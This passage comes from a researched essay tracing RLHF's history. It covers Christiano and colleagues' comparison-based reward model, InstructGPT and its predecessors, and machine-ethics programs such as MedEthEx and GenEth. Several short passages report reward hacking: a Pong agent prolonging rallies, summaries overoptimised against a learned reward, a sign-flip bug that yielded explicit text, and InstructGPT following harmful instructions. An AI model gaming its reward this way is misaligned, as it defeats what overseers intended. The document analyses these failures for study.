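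Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The program discards the pairs that the person could not compare, treating them as missing data, whereas the German group had treated incomparable outcomes as a real feature of people's preferences.

The two clips usually begin in different situations, so one may look better only because the agent was already winning. For the Atari games, people were therefore instructed to ignore how the agent got into its position and judge only what happened in the clip.

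### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person's choice depends on the total reward in each clip. If σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,\,a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,\,a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,\,a^2_t)}}$$

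This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip scored by the sum of its rewards. Chess ratings work much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of the first clip 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. It gives the steps of the second clip 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.2. The formula then gives a probability of 3.32/(3.32 + 1.22), or about 73%, that the person will choose the first clip.

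The real algorithm also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. This makes little difference when two clips are close, but a lot when they are far apart. If one clip leads by ten points, the uncorrected formula gives a person about one chance in 22,000 of choosing the other. A single accidental choice would then count as strong evidence against the reward model, and training might distort the rewards to fit it. With the correction, the chance of choosing the lower-scoring clip never falls below 5%. Christiano and colleagues thus assumed that some mistakes have nothing to do with the gap in quality, whereas Akrour and colleagues had assumed in 2014 that experts stop making mistakes once the gap is large enough.

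Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

Here μ represents the person's answer. If they chose the first clip, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. If they called it a tie, both are one half. In the example, the pair adds 0.35 to the loss if the person chose the first clip and 1.23 if they chose the second. Training changes the rewards so that high losses like the second become rarer.

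A person who prefers a clip doesn't say which moment in it was good. The reward model can infer this only from many comparisons. If people keep preferring clips in which the agent shoots an enemy ship, whatever else happens in them, the best explanation is that shooting ships earns a high reward. Asking about finished clips avoids a problem in TAMER, which had to estimate its trainer's reaction time to match each key press to an action.

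As in any Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so the algorithm shifts the rewards to an average of zero. This arbitrary choice could affect behaviour in a task that can end early, because a positive reward at every step encourages the agent to prolong the task and a negative one encourages it to finish sooner. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their experiments, although for a different reason. If a simulation stops whenever a robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling is bad without any human feedback. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

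### Choosing the clips

In most experiments, the system trained an ensemble of three reward models and averaged their rescaled outputs. Each model was trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, so their predictions tended to differ more where there was less evidence. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the predictions differed most.

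This is cruder than APRIL's rule, which estimates how much an answer would improve the final result. Christiano and colleagues wrote that such a rule would be ideal, but left it for later work. In some tasks, their own rule did worse than choosing clips at random.

The researchers asked for many comparisons early in training and fewer later. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The reward model needed early comparisons to become reasonably accurate, and later ones to stay accurate as the agent learned to do new things.

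### What the agents learned

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. Contractors read a short description of each task and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. They typically spent three to five seconds on each pair, so each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

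Most of the eight simulated robotics tasks involved making a robot run, hop or swim. With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for movements that usually led to success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors judging Ant had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn faster than the program's answers did.

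The seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were harder. Human feedback usually worked about as well as the same number of answers from the program, or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent they trained beat one trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm. In Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even the program's answers didn't produce an agent as good as one trained on the game's own score.

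Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. One author supplied the feedback for two of the eight robotics tasks. The experiments are good evidence that the method works with real people, but weaker evidence about exactly how human answers compare with a program's.

The researchers then taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned in less than an hour, from 900 comparisons, to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. There was no true reward to measure, so the evidence consists of videos.

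When the researchers gathered all the feedback at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The reward model had learned only from clips of an untrained agent. As the policy improved, it reached situations those clips didn't cover, and it maximised a reward that was only partly right. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

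They also tested other design choices. In the robotics tasks, comparing single frames taught the agent much less than comparing clips. Longer clips were more informative overall but less informative per frame. They chose the shortest length at which people did not spend most of their time working out what was happening. In robotics, training the reward model on comparisons also worked much better than training it on the exact total reward of each clip, because those totals varied so widely in size. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

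"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36, while the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, it suggested that further savings in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns.

The instructions also illustrate what "human preferences" meant in 2017. People had to select the clip in which "better things happen", and the instructions defined "better" for each task. Hopper should move to the right. In Space Invaders, the agent should shoot enemy ships and avoid being shot. In Enduro, one set of instructions favoured overtaking as many cars as possible, while another favoured staying level with them. The algorithm learned either goal in the same way, just as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had learned from both nice and nasty drivers.

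### Stated debts

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as the Paris group's papers of 2012 and 2014, which also learned a score from comparisons and then looked for behaviour that scored well. They claimed to have made the approach work on a much larger scale. The earlier tasks had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the score was a weighted sum of features. The new robots had dozens, and a neural network learned the score without hand-made features.

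The Paris group had asked its experts to judge whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which required about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. They took the idea of clips from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in Oregon and said they closely followed that group's way of asking questions, but they did not adopt its assumption that a person compares each clip with an ideal policy. They also pointed out that the Oregon experiments had used simulated answers, and doubted whether the method would work with real people.

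"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the approaches of TAMER and COACH as less similar to its own. COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to master. The paper acknowledges that TAMER also learns a reward function, but only for tasks that an agent can learn fairly quickly. Lambert begins his history of RLHF with TAMER, as one of the first papers to take a similar approach. Both descriptions are reasonable, because TAMER had a learned model of human judgement nine years earlier, but the 2017 paper's comparisons, clips and formula for turning them into rewards came from elsewhere.

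Inverse reinforcement learning played a smaller part. Christiano and colleagues cited Ng and Russell but noted that the method does not directly apply to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They also said their work could be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human may only state preferences. This seems to be an interpretation of their work rather than a source for it, because their algorithm doesn't use the solution from the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper or treat the contractors as teachers who choose their answers strategically.

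Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same curve, but Christiano and colleagues credited it to Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistics paper and to the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They did not cite Ziebart. The equation most closely associated with RLHF therefore probably came directly from the study of human choice rather than through inverse reinforcement learning.

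### The 45 references

The references fall into eight groups.

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from ratings, rankings and other queries | 13 | Akrour and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues; Fürnkranz and colleagues |
| Learning from a trainer's live feedback | 5 | Knox and Stone; MacGlashan and colleagues |
| Interactive design outside reinforcement learning | 4 | Brochu and colleagues |
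| Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from demonstrations | 7 | Ng and Russell; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 5 | The original work on Atari games |
| Software and test environments | 4 | The Atari and robot simulators |
| Models of choice and rating | 4 | Bradley and Terry; Luce; Shepard; Elo |
| Risks from AI | 3 | Bostrom; Russell; Amodei and colleagues |

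A few works could go in more than one group, but none of them comes from machine ethics.

The paper's larger motive comes from the three works on risk: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Scientific American* article "Should we fear supersmart robots?", and "Concrete problems in AI safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others. Christiano and colleagues cited them for the worry that the objectives of reinforcement learning systems will not match human values. The researchers hoped that powerful systems would eventually serve "complex human values" and not just simple goals.

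The paper could have cited machine ethics here, since it was about giving machines human values and *Moral Machines* had been in print for eight years. Lack of space is not a good explanation for the omission, because the paper cites a website where visitors breed pictures and a project that evolves ways of playing Super Mario. The researchers evidently looked quite widely for earlier work in which people's preferences guide a machine. However, those projects had working systems that learned from human choices, while Wallach's robot was only a proposal, so the researchers could have known about it and seen no reason to mention it. The list is strong evidence that they took no method from machine ethics, but it doesn't prove that they had never read any.

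### The authors

Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. Tom Brown gave no affiliation. Both organisations were trying to build more capable AI and were also interested in its risks.

Their training was mostly technical. Christiano studied theoretical computer science at Berkeley and had links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Legg and Leike both did their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of ideal reinforcement learning agents. Amodei's doctorate was in physics. Legg had also co-written DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari games, and Leike had co-written one on agents that are penalised for observing their rewards. Both are among the 2017 paper's 45 references.

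The acknowledgements thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who read drafts of the paper and had earlier co-written a 2016 paper on inferring a reward from the scores people give. No founder of machine ethics is thanked.

### From games to language models

The 2017 paper tested its method on backflips and Atari games, which are very different from a chatbot's task. Three later OpenAI papers, all co-authored by Christiano, made most of the advances needed to apply the method to chatbots.

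| Work | What people judged | Amount of human feedback | Options at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips of robots and games | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task | 2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuations and summaries of text | 5,000 to 60,000 choices in the main results | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | About 65,000 comparisons | 2 |
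| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Responses to many kinds of request | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 4 to 9 |

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, a language model that could already write fluent English. People read a passage and picked the best of four continuations, which saved them from reading a new passage for every pair. The formula extends easily to four options:

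$$P(b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

Here *x* is the passage and the *y*'s are the four continuations. A continuation with a score of 1 has about a 48% chance of being chosen if the other three have scores of 0.

An agent that learns Pong starts from nothing, but a language model has a good deal to lose. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for a positive tone without any restraint, the model wrote strings of repeated cheerful words. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy π made a text more likely than the original model ρ did:

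$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. If training makes a summary ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. They credited the idea to work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue; it did not come from the 2017 paper.

After training on 5,000 human choices, the new model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was a positive tone, and 86% when it was vivid description. When trained to summarise, using 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Judges still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons, probably because they had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying,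 and a copied sentence is easy to check.

A more alarming example came from a programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model's text stayed fluent, but training pushed it toward the lowest scores. The judges were told to give low scores to sexually explicit passages, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

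Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to comparing two options and put much more work into collecting human judgments. They gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked how often the judges agreed with the researchers. They also gathered feedback in large batches, because Ziegler and colleagues had found it hard to control quality when the model learned from each answer as it arrived. Summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters then beat the human-written ones 61% of the time. Those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, did so 43% of the time.

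They also measured what happens when a model is optimised too strongly for the learned reward. At first the summaries improved. With stronger optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were inversely related to people's preferences. The endless rallies in Pong were a similar failure.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs for training the reward model. People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

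By the researchers' own labels, only about 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement, and 0.4% contained an explicit safety constraint. The model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps its greatest limitation, and a machine ethicist would have considered it the central problem.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said they trained the model on the preferences of these contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and not on human values in general. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, see the move from control problems to language as the main source of risk in learning human preferences. A robot's task usually has a clear measure of success, while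 what people value in language is often vague or disputed, yet the optimisation methods changed little.

### What the later papers cite

All three papers state a safety motive. Ziegler and colleagues thought that learning rewards from language would help make reinforcement learning both safe and practical. Stiennon and colleagues worried that the mistakes of more powerful systems would be harder to spot. Ouyang and colleagues presented their work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and cited DeepMind's 2018 proposal to use reward models for that purpose.

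The 2019 paper has just under 50 references and the 2020 paper has 73. The references cover language models, summarisation, translation, dialogue and reinforcement learning, and none is from machine ethics. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to research on ranking search results, including work by Thorsten Joachims, whose ranking program the Paris group had used in 2011.

These reference lists are weaker evidence than the one from 2017, because they also leave out known ancestors. None of the three papers cites Akrour, Wilson, Knox, or Ng and Russell. By then, researchers cited Christiano and colleagues in place of all the earlier work. Lambert and colleagues noticed that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, and attributed this mainly to how engineers arrived at a stable method. Since the later papers omit even methods that the 2017 paper discussed,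 their omission of machine ethics is, by itself, little evidence that it was not a source.

InstructGPT's list comes closest to moral philosophy. It includes Iason Gabriel's 2020 article "Artificial intelligence, values, and alignment", which Ouyang and colleagues used to distinguish instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Gabriel argued for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Ouyang and colleagues chose to follow the user's apparent intention instead, because it was simpler, and called for more research on the alternative. They also cited a 2021 paper by Nahian and colleagues on training agents with a "normative prior", a model of what people consider acceptable behaviour. This approach is close to the aims of machine ethics, but they mention this work in only one sentence on related work, and InstructGPT's training procedure contains nothing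 like it.

A quick search of the list by surname could mislead. The Wallach listed is Hanna Wallach, who studies bias in language technology. The two Andersons co-wrote papers on navigation instructions and on making language models less toxic, and neither is Michael or Susan Leigh Anderson. Joanna Bryson has written about the ethics of robots, but the listed paper she co-wrote is about bias in word statistics.

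However, people with a background in ethics had some contact with the project. Amanda Askell, a co-author, is a philosopher by training. The acknowledgements also thank Brian Green, Irina Raicu and Subbu Vincent, of the applied ethics centre at Santa Clara University, for discussing the approach. By then the method was five years old, and the three steps that Ouyang and colleagues used came from the summarisation work of 2019 and 2020.

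## Systems in machine ethics that learned from examples

In 2006, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published an issue on machine ethics. It contained "Why Machine Ethics?" by Allen and colleagues, and articles in which the Andersons, the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Bruce McLaren described working programs. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips eleven years later, so the inventors of RLHF could have borrowed methods from the field as well as ideas.

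### From moral arithmetic to duties

The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen started with JEREMY, a program that did not learn from examples. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it applies Jeremy Bentham's principle that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. The user lists everyone an action would affect and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel and how likely this is. JEREMY converts the amount to a number from −2 to 2 and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two for each person, and adds up the results. For example, an action that is very likely to please one person somewhat, and somewhat likely to displease another very much, scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2), or −0.2.

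Choosing the action with the highest total is much like maximising expected reward, although here a moral theory fixes the reward in advance. Anderson and her colleagues rejected the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong.

They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered no method except intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The team hoped that a program could find a method by generalising from cases on which ethicists agree. Besides preventing harmful behaviour by autonomous machines, they wanted to solve this problem in ethical theory, which no RLHF paper set out to do.

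### A patient refuses treatment

The resulting program, MedEthEx, deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of distortions such as pain or irrational fear.

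MedEthEx learned from four cases. For each case, an ethicist scored two possible actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and said which action was right.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Scores for trying again (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Scores for accepting (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
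| 2. Medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program works with the differences between the two actions' scores. In the chemotherapy case, subtracting the scores for accepting from those for trying again gives 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. This is a positive example, because trying again is right. Subtracting the other way round gives −2, −2 and 2, which is a negative example.

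MedEthEx then uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If Δ stands for one action's lead over the other on a duty, the learned rule makes the first action preferable when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
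4. Δbenefit ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

Trying again with the chemotherapy patient meets the third condition, because it scores 2 points better than accepting the refusal on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. Accepting the refusal meets none of the conditions, so the program recommends trying again. Under the program's rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

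The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. In nine of them, the decision is fully autonomous and the health worker should accept it. In seven of the other nine, the health worker should try again. The rule that MedEthEx learned from four cases gives the right answer in all 18.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because people had already done much of the work by reducing each patient's story to three numbers. The rule is also unreliable outside this dilemma. If two actions differ only in benefit, by 2, each meets the second condition when compared with the other, so the rule ranks each above the other. This can't happen in the 18 cases, where the actions always differ on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues accepted that parts of the rule were speculative and planned to correct it when new cases contradicted it.

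### Could a reward function have done the same?

Anderson and colleagues argued that simply giving each duty a weight can't capture how the duties interact. The four training cases are enough to show this. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. Cases 2 and 4 require

$$a > b \quad\text{and}\quad b > \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

so *a* must be positive. Cases 3 and 1 then require

$$h + b > a \quad\text{and}\quad h + b < \tfrac{3}{4}a$$

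which is impossible if *a* is positive. Abbeel and Ng's driving program and the original TAMER both used weighted sums of features. With these three duty scores as the features, neither could have reproduced even four judgements.

But a numerical score can rise in unequal steps. Suppose an action earns two points per unit for preventing harm and one per unit for benefit, while autonomy scores of −1, +1 and +2 earn 0, 3 and 20 points. In the chemotherapy case, trying again earns 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points and accepting earns −2 − 1 + 3 = 0. This scoring gives the right answer in all 18 cases, and a neural network like the reward model of 2017 could learn such unequal steps. The failure of simple weights is therefore a good reason to avoid a linear reward, but not to avoid rewards altogether.

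The team also preferred rules because people can read them and trace each part to the cases that produced it, whereas a neural network's score is much harder to explain.

### GenEth

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that builds up its list by asking an ethicist about each new case, so it can work on different kinds of dilemma.

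One of GenEth's examples is a car that must decide whether to take control from the driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. Leaving the driver in control scores 2 points higher than taking control on respecting the driver's autonomy, and the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane. GenEth starts with a rule so general that every action counts as preferable to every other, then tightens the rule until it excludes the wrong answer. Here the wrong answer is taking control, which scores 2 points lower on autonomy, so GenEth only has to require that the preferred action score no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.

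In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane although nothing is in the way, and the car should take control. Taking control has a lead of 2 on staying in lane and −2 on autonomy. The first rule would forbid it, so GenEth adds an alternative that allows an action with a lead of at least 1 on staying in lane. After six cases, the rule has five alternatives. The rule generally lets the car stop a driver from speeding, but not a driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital.

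If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then add a relevant feature that was not scored or use a finer scale. A similar check could have helped the Paris group's maze robot when its sensor readings failed to distinguish progress from standing in an open space.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, while the other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so this was only partly a test of how well the rules extended to new cases.

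The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The team had chosen medicine partly because ethicists seemed to agree more there than in other fields.

### A network that classifies killings

Guarini trained a neural network to label actions as permissible or impermissible. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes the first version, which learned from 22 cases such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved". It then classified another 38 cases fairly well. But it could acquire a bias against men or women if the training cases didn't show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. It also couldn't give reasons for its answers, an ability Guarini considered essential for a more complete artificial moral agent.

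*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later version called the Moral Case Classifier. It reads a case one phrase at a time, starting with who acts, whether they kill someone or allow them to die, and who the victim is. Most cases then add motives or consequences. The network has 24 internal units that build a representation of the case, and one output unit trained to produce 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. It learned better when it was also given the right answer for the unfinished case after each phrase.

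The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that people can tell right from wrong without general principles, and had suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini explored this philosophical question by studying the network's internal units to see whether it classified cases without such principles. The permissible and impermissible cases formed two separate groups, but by a statistical measure of distance, the internal representation of one case was closer to the permissible group even though the network had learned to classify it as impermissible and did so. In that case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which also spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini meant this to resemble an abortion after rape.

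Guarini's explanation was that each feature counts for or against an action, and that killing had outweighed the others in the final answer. The network thus seemed to have learned something like principles after all, though they had exceptions. Guarini had chosen the answers to reflect views that some people hold, without endorsing them.

### Programs that compare dilemmas

McLaren's programs worked from examples but did not learn a rule or a label from them. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes one that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one, a young lawyer must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled this kind of transaction. In the other, a baseball coach discovers that his star player is three months over the age limit.

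People first describe each case in a formal language that includes about 80 types of relationship between the characters. Truth-Teller then matches the reasons in the two cases, identifies which are stronger or more selfish, selects those that matter to an argument, and writes a comparison without recommending what anyone should do. In this comparison, both men have a reason of fairness to be honest, but Victor's is stronger because a client places more trust in a lawyer. The comparison also includes an argument for the other side, that Terry would set an example for children.

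Five professional ethicists scored Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of cases. They judged the quality of its arguments, whereas the ethicists who tested GenEth judged that program's decisions. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, takes a single dilemma in engineering ethics and finds past cases and principles that may be relevant. Neither Truth-Teller nor SIROCCO decides the dilemmas it is given.

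### How far Wallach and Allen specified bottom-up learning

Wallach and Allen's idea of bottom-up learning is broad enough for later authors to place RLHF under it, but it is not an algorithm. Wallach left open who would reward his imagined robot, how large the rewards would be and what the robot would do with them, so an engineer would have had to invent the whole learning procedure. In TAMER, which appeared at about the same time, Knox and Stone specified each step, from the trainer's key press to the agent's new prediction.

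In 2007 Wallach wrote that solutions to problems in machine ethics might come from advances in machine learning, in computing with emotions or in artificial life, rather than from direct work on moral decisions.

Wallach and Allen's more detailed proposal took a different approach. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, which they wrote with the computer scientist Stan Franklin, started from a theory of human consciousness. Franklin had turned this theory into a design called LIDA, in which separate modules work through a cycle about five times a second. Wallach liked the design because emotional reactions could enter a decision at one stage and moral rules at another. But he thought it would be hard to know whether such a machine could meet the standards for a moral agent until someone built it.

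### What reward learning could have borrowed

MedEthEx and the reward models of RLHF both learn from a person's choice between two options. Among RLHF's ancestors, the German group's 2011 method is the most similar to MedEthEx, as it also learned which of two actions is better in a given situation. But the German group built on its own earlier work, and neither its algorithm nor any of the others, from TAMER to the 2017 paper, contains anything like the Andersons' minimum leads on each duty. Statisticians had studied pairwise judgements for decades, so this similarity is too general to be evidence of borrowing.

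The methods also treat disagreement differently. Inductive logic programming, as the Andersons used it, looks for a rule without exceptions, so they trained their programs only on cases where ethicists agreed. They also thought that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. RLHF has to learn from people who often disagree, as OpenAI's contractors did. The Bradley-Terry formula can fit opposite answers about the same pair of options, which a rule without exceptions cannot, because it predicts only how often people will choose each option.

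A person must describe every new case to MedEthEx in terms of duties, which is an even greater practical obstacle. An agent learning an Atari game takes far too many actions for a person to describe each one, so Christiano and colleagues needed a reward model that could score them automatically.

None of these moral programs learned by trial and error. They judged single cases whose likely consequences someone had already worked out. A chatbot trained with RLHF usually faces a one-step problem too, but it learns to write responses that score well, while MedEthEx only chooses between two actions that people supply. The Andersons came closest to controlling behaviour when they proposed that a robot use a rule from GenEth to sort its possible actions at every moment, but the robot would consult the rule each time rather than train a policy on it.

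### When machine ethics took up reinforcement learning

The Andersons do not seem to have borrowed from reward learning either. Their 2006 article has 11 references, mostly to moral philosophy, medical ethics and their own work. The 2014 GenEth paper has 18, including works by Gips, Guarini, McLaren, and Allen, Varner and Zinser. Neither list contains a work on inverse reinforcement learning or learning from human reward, although Abbeel and Ng's paper appeared in 2004 and TAMER in 2008.

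Anderson and Anderson considered some other kinds of machine learning. They rejected support vector machines, the family of methods behind the Paris group's ranking program, mainly because their results are hard to explain. They also thought logical rules were better suited to ethics, where agreed examples are scarce. Truth-Teller came three years before Russell's 1998 abstract, so it could not have drawn on inverse reinforcement learning as he framed it.

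Machine ethics took up reinforcement learning in earnest much later. For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work that combined the two and narrowed 605 results to a few dozen papers. They named a 2015 workshop paper by Stuart Armstrong as an early example and found that the number of papers rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023, the last full year they covered. Most of the growth came after the 2017 paper on human preferences, too late to have influenced it. Earlier surveys of machine ethics had found mostly top-down systems and a few hybrids, and Vishwanath and colleagues class GenEth as a hybrid.

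Their figures probably overstate how much machine ethicists themselves had changed, because the search also included the term "value alignment", which the Berkeley group used. One of the seven papers they list under inverse reinforcement learning, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, involves a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. Another paper, co-written by Peter Stone in 2019, used human reinforcement to teach an agent where people prefer colours to go in Tetris. Vishwanath and colleagues doubted that examples like these had much to do with ethics.

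Other papers were closer to the original aims of machine ethics. In one from 2019, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used human demonstrations to teach an agent to play a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong.

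## Where the two literatures met

The paper on vegan Pac-Man came two years after Christiano and colleagues had trained networks on human comparisons, so it could not have influenced them. But people interested in machine ethics and people interested in learned rewards had been meeting, and sometimes citing one another, since about 2011. These contacts began too late to influence inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER or the first preference-based papers. The methods they could have influenced are cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016, and COACH and Christiano and colleagues' method in 2017.

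### The Singularity Institute and the name "machine ethics"

A few personal links are older. Wallach recalled in his interview with the Future of Life Institute that Nick Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had started the Yale working group he later chaired. In 2003 Bostrom published an essay on the ethics of advanced AI in a volume co-edited by Iva Smit, who worked with Wallach and Allen. Christiano and colleagues later cited Bostrom, who belonged to the early circle around machine ethics, but only for his warnings about AI risk in *Superintelligence*.

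The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally called its subject "friendly AI", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Wallach, machine ethicists were thinking about first steps towards moral sensitivity in ordinary computers and robots, while the friendly AI researchers started from superintelligence and asked how anyone could control it. By November 2011 the institute was also using the term "machine ethics", in the abstract of the book chapter *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2011).

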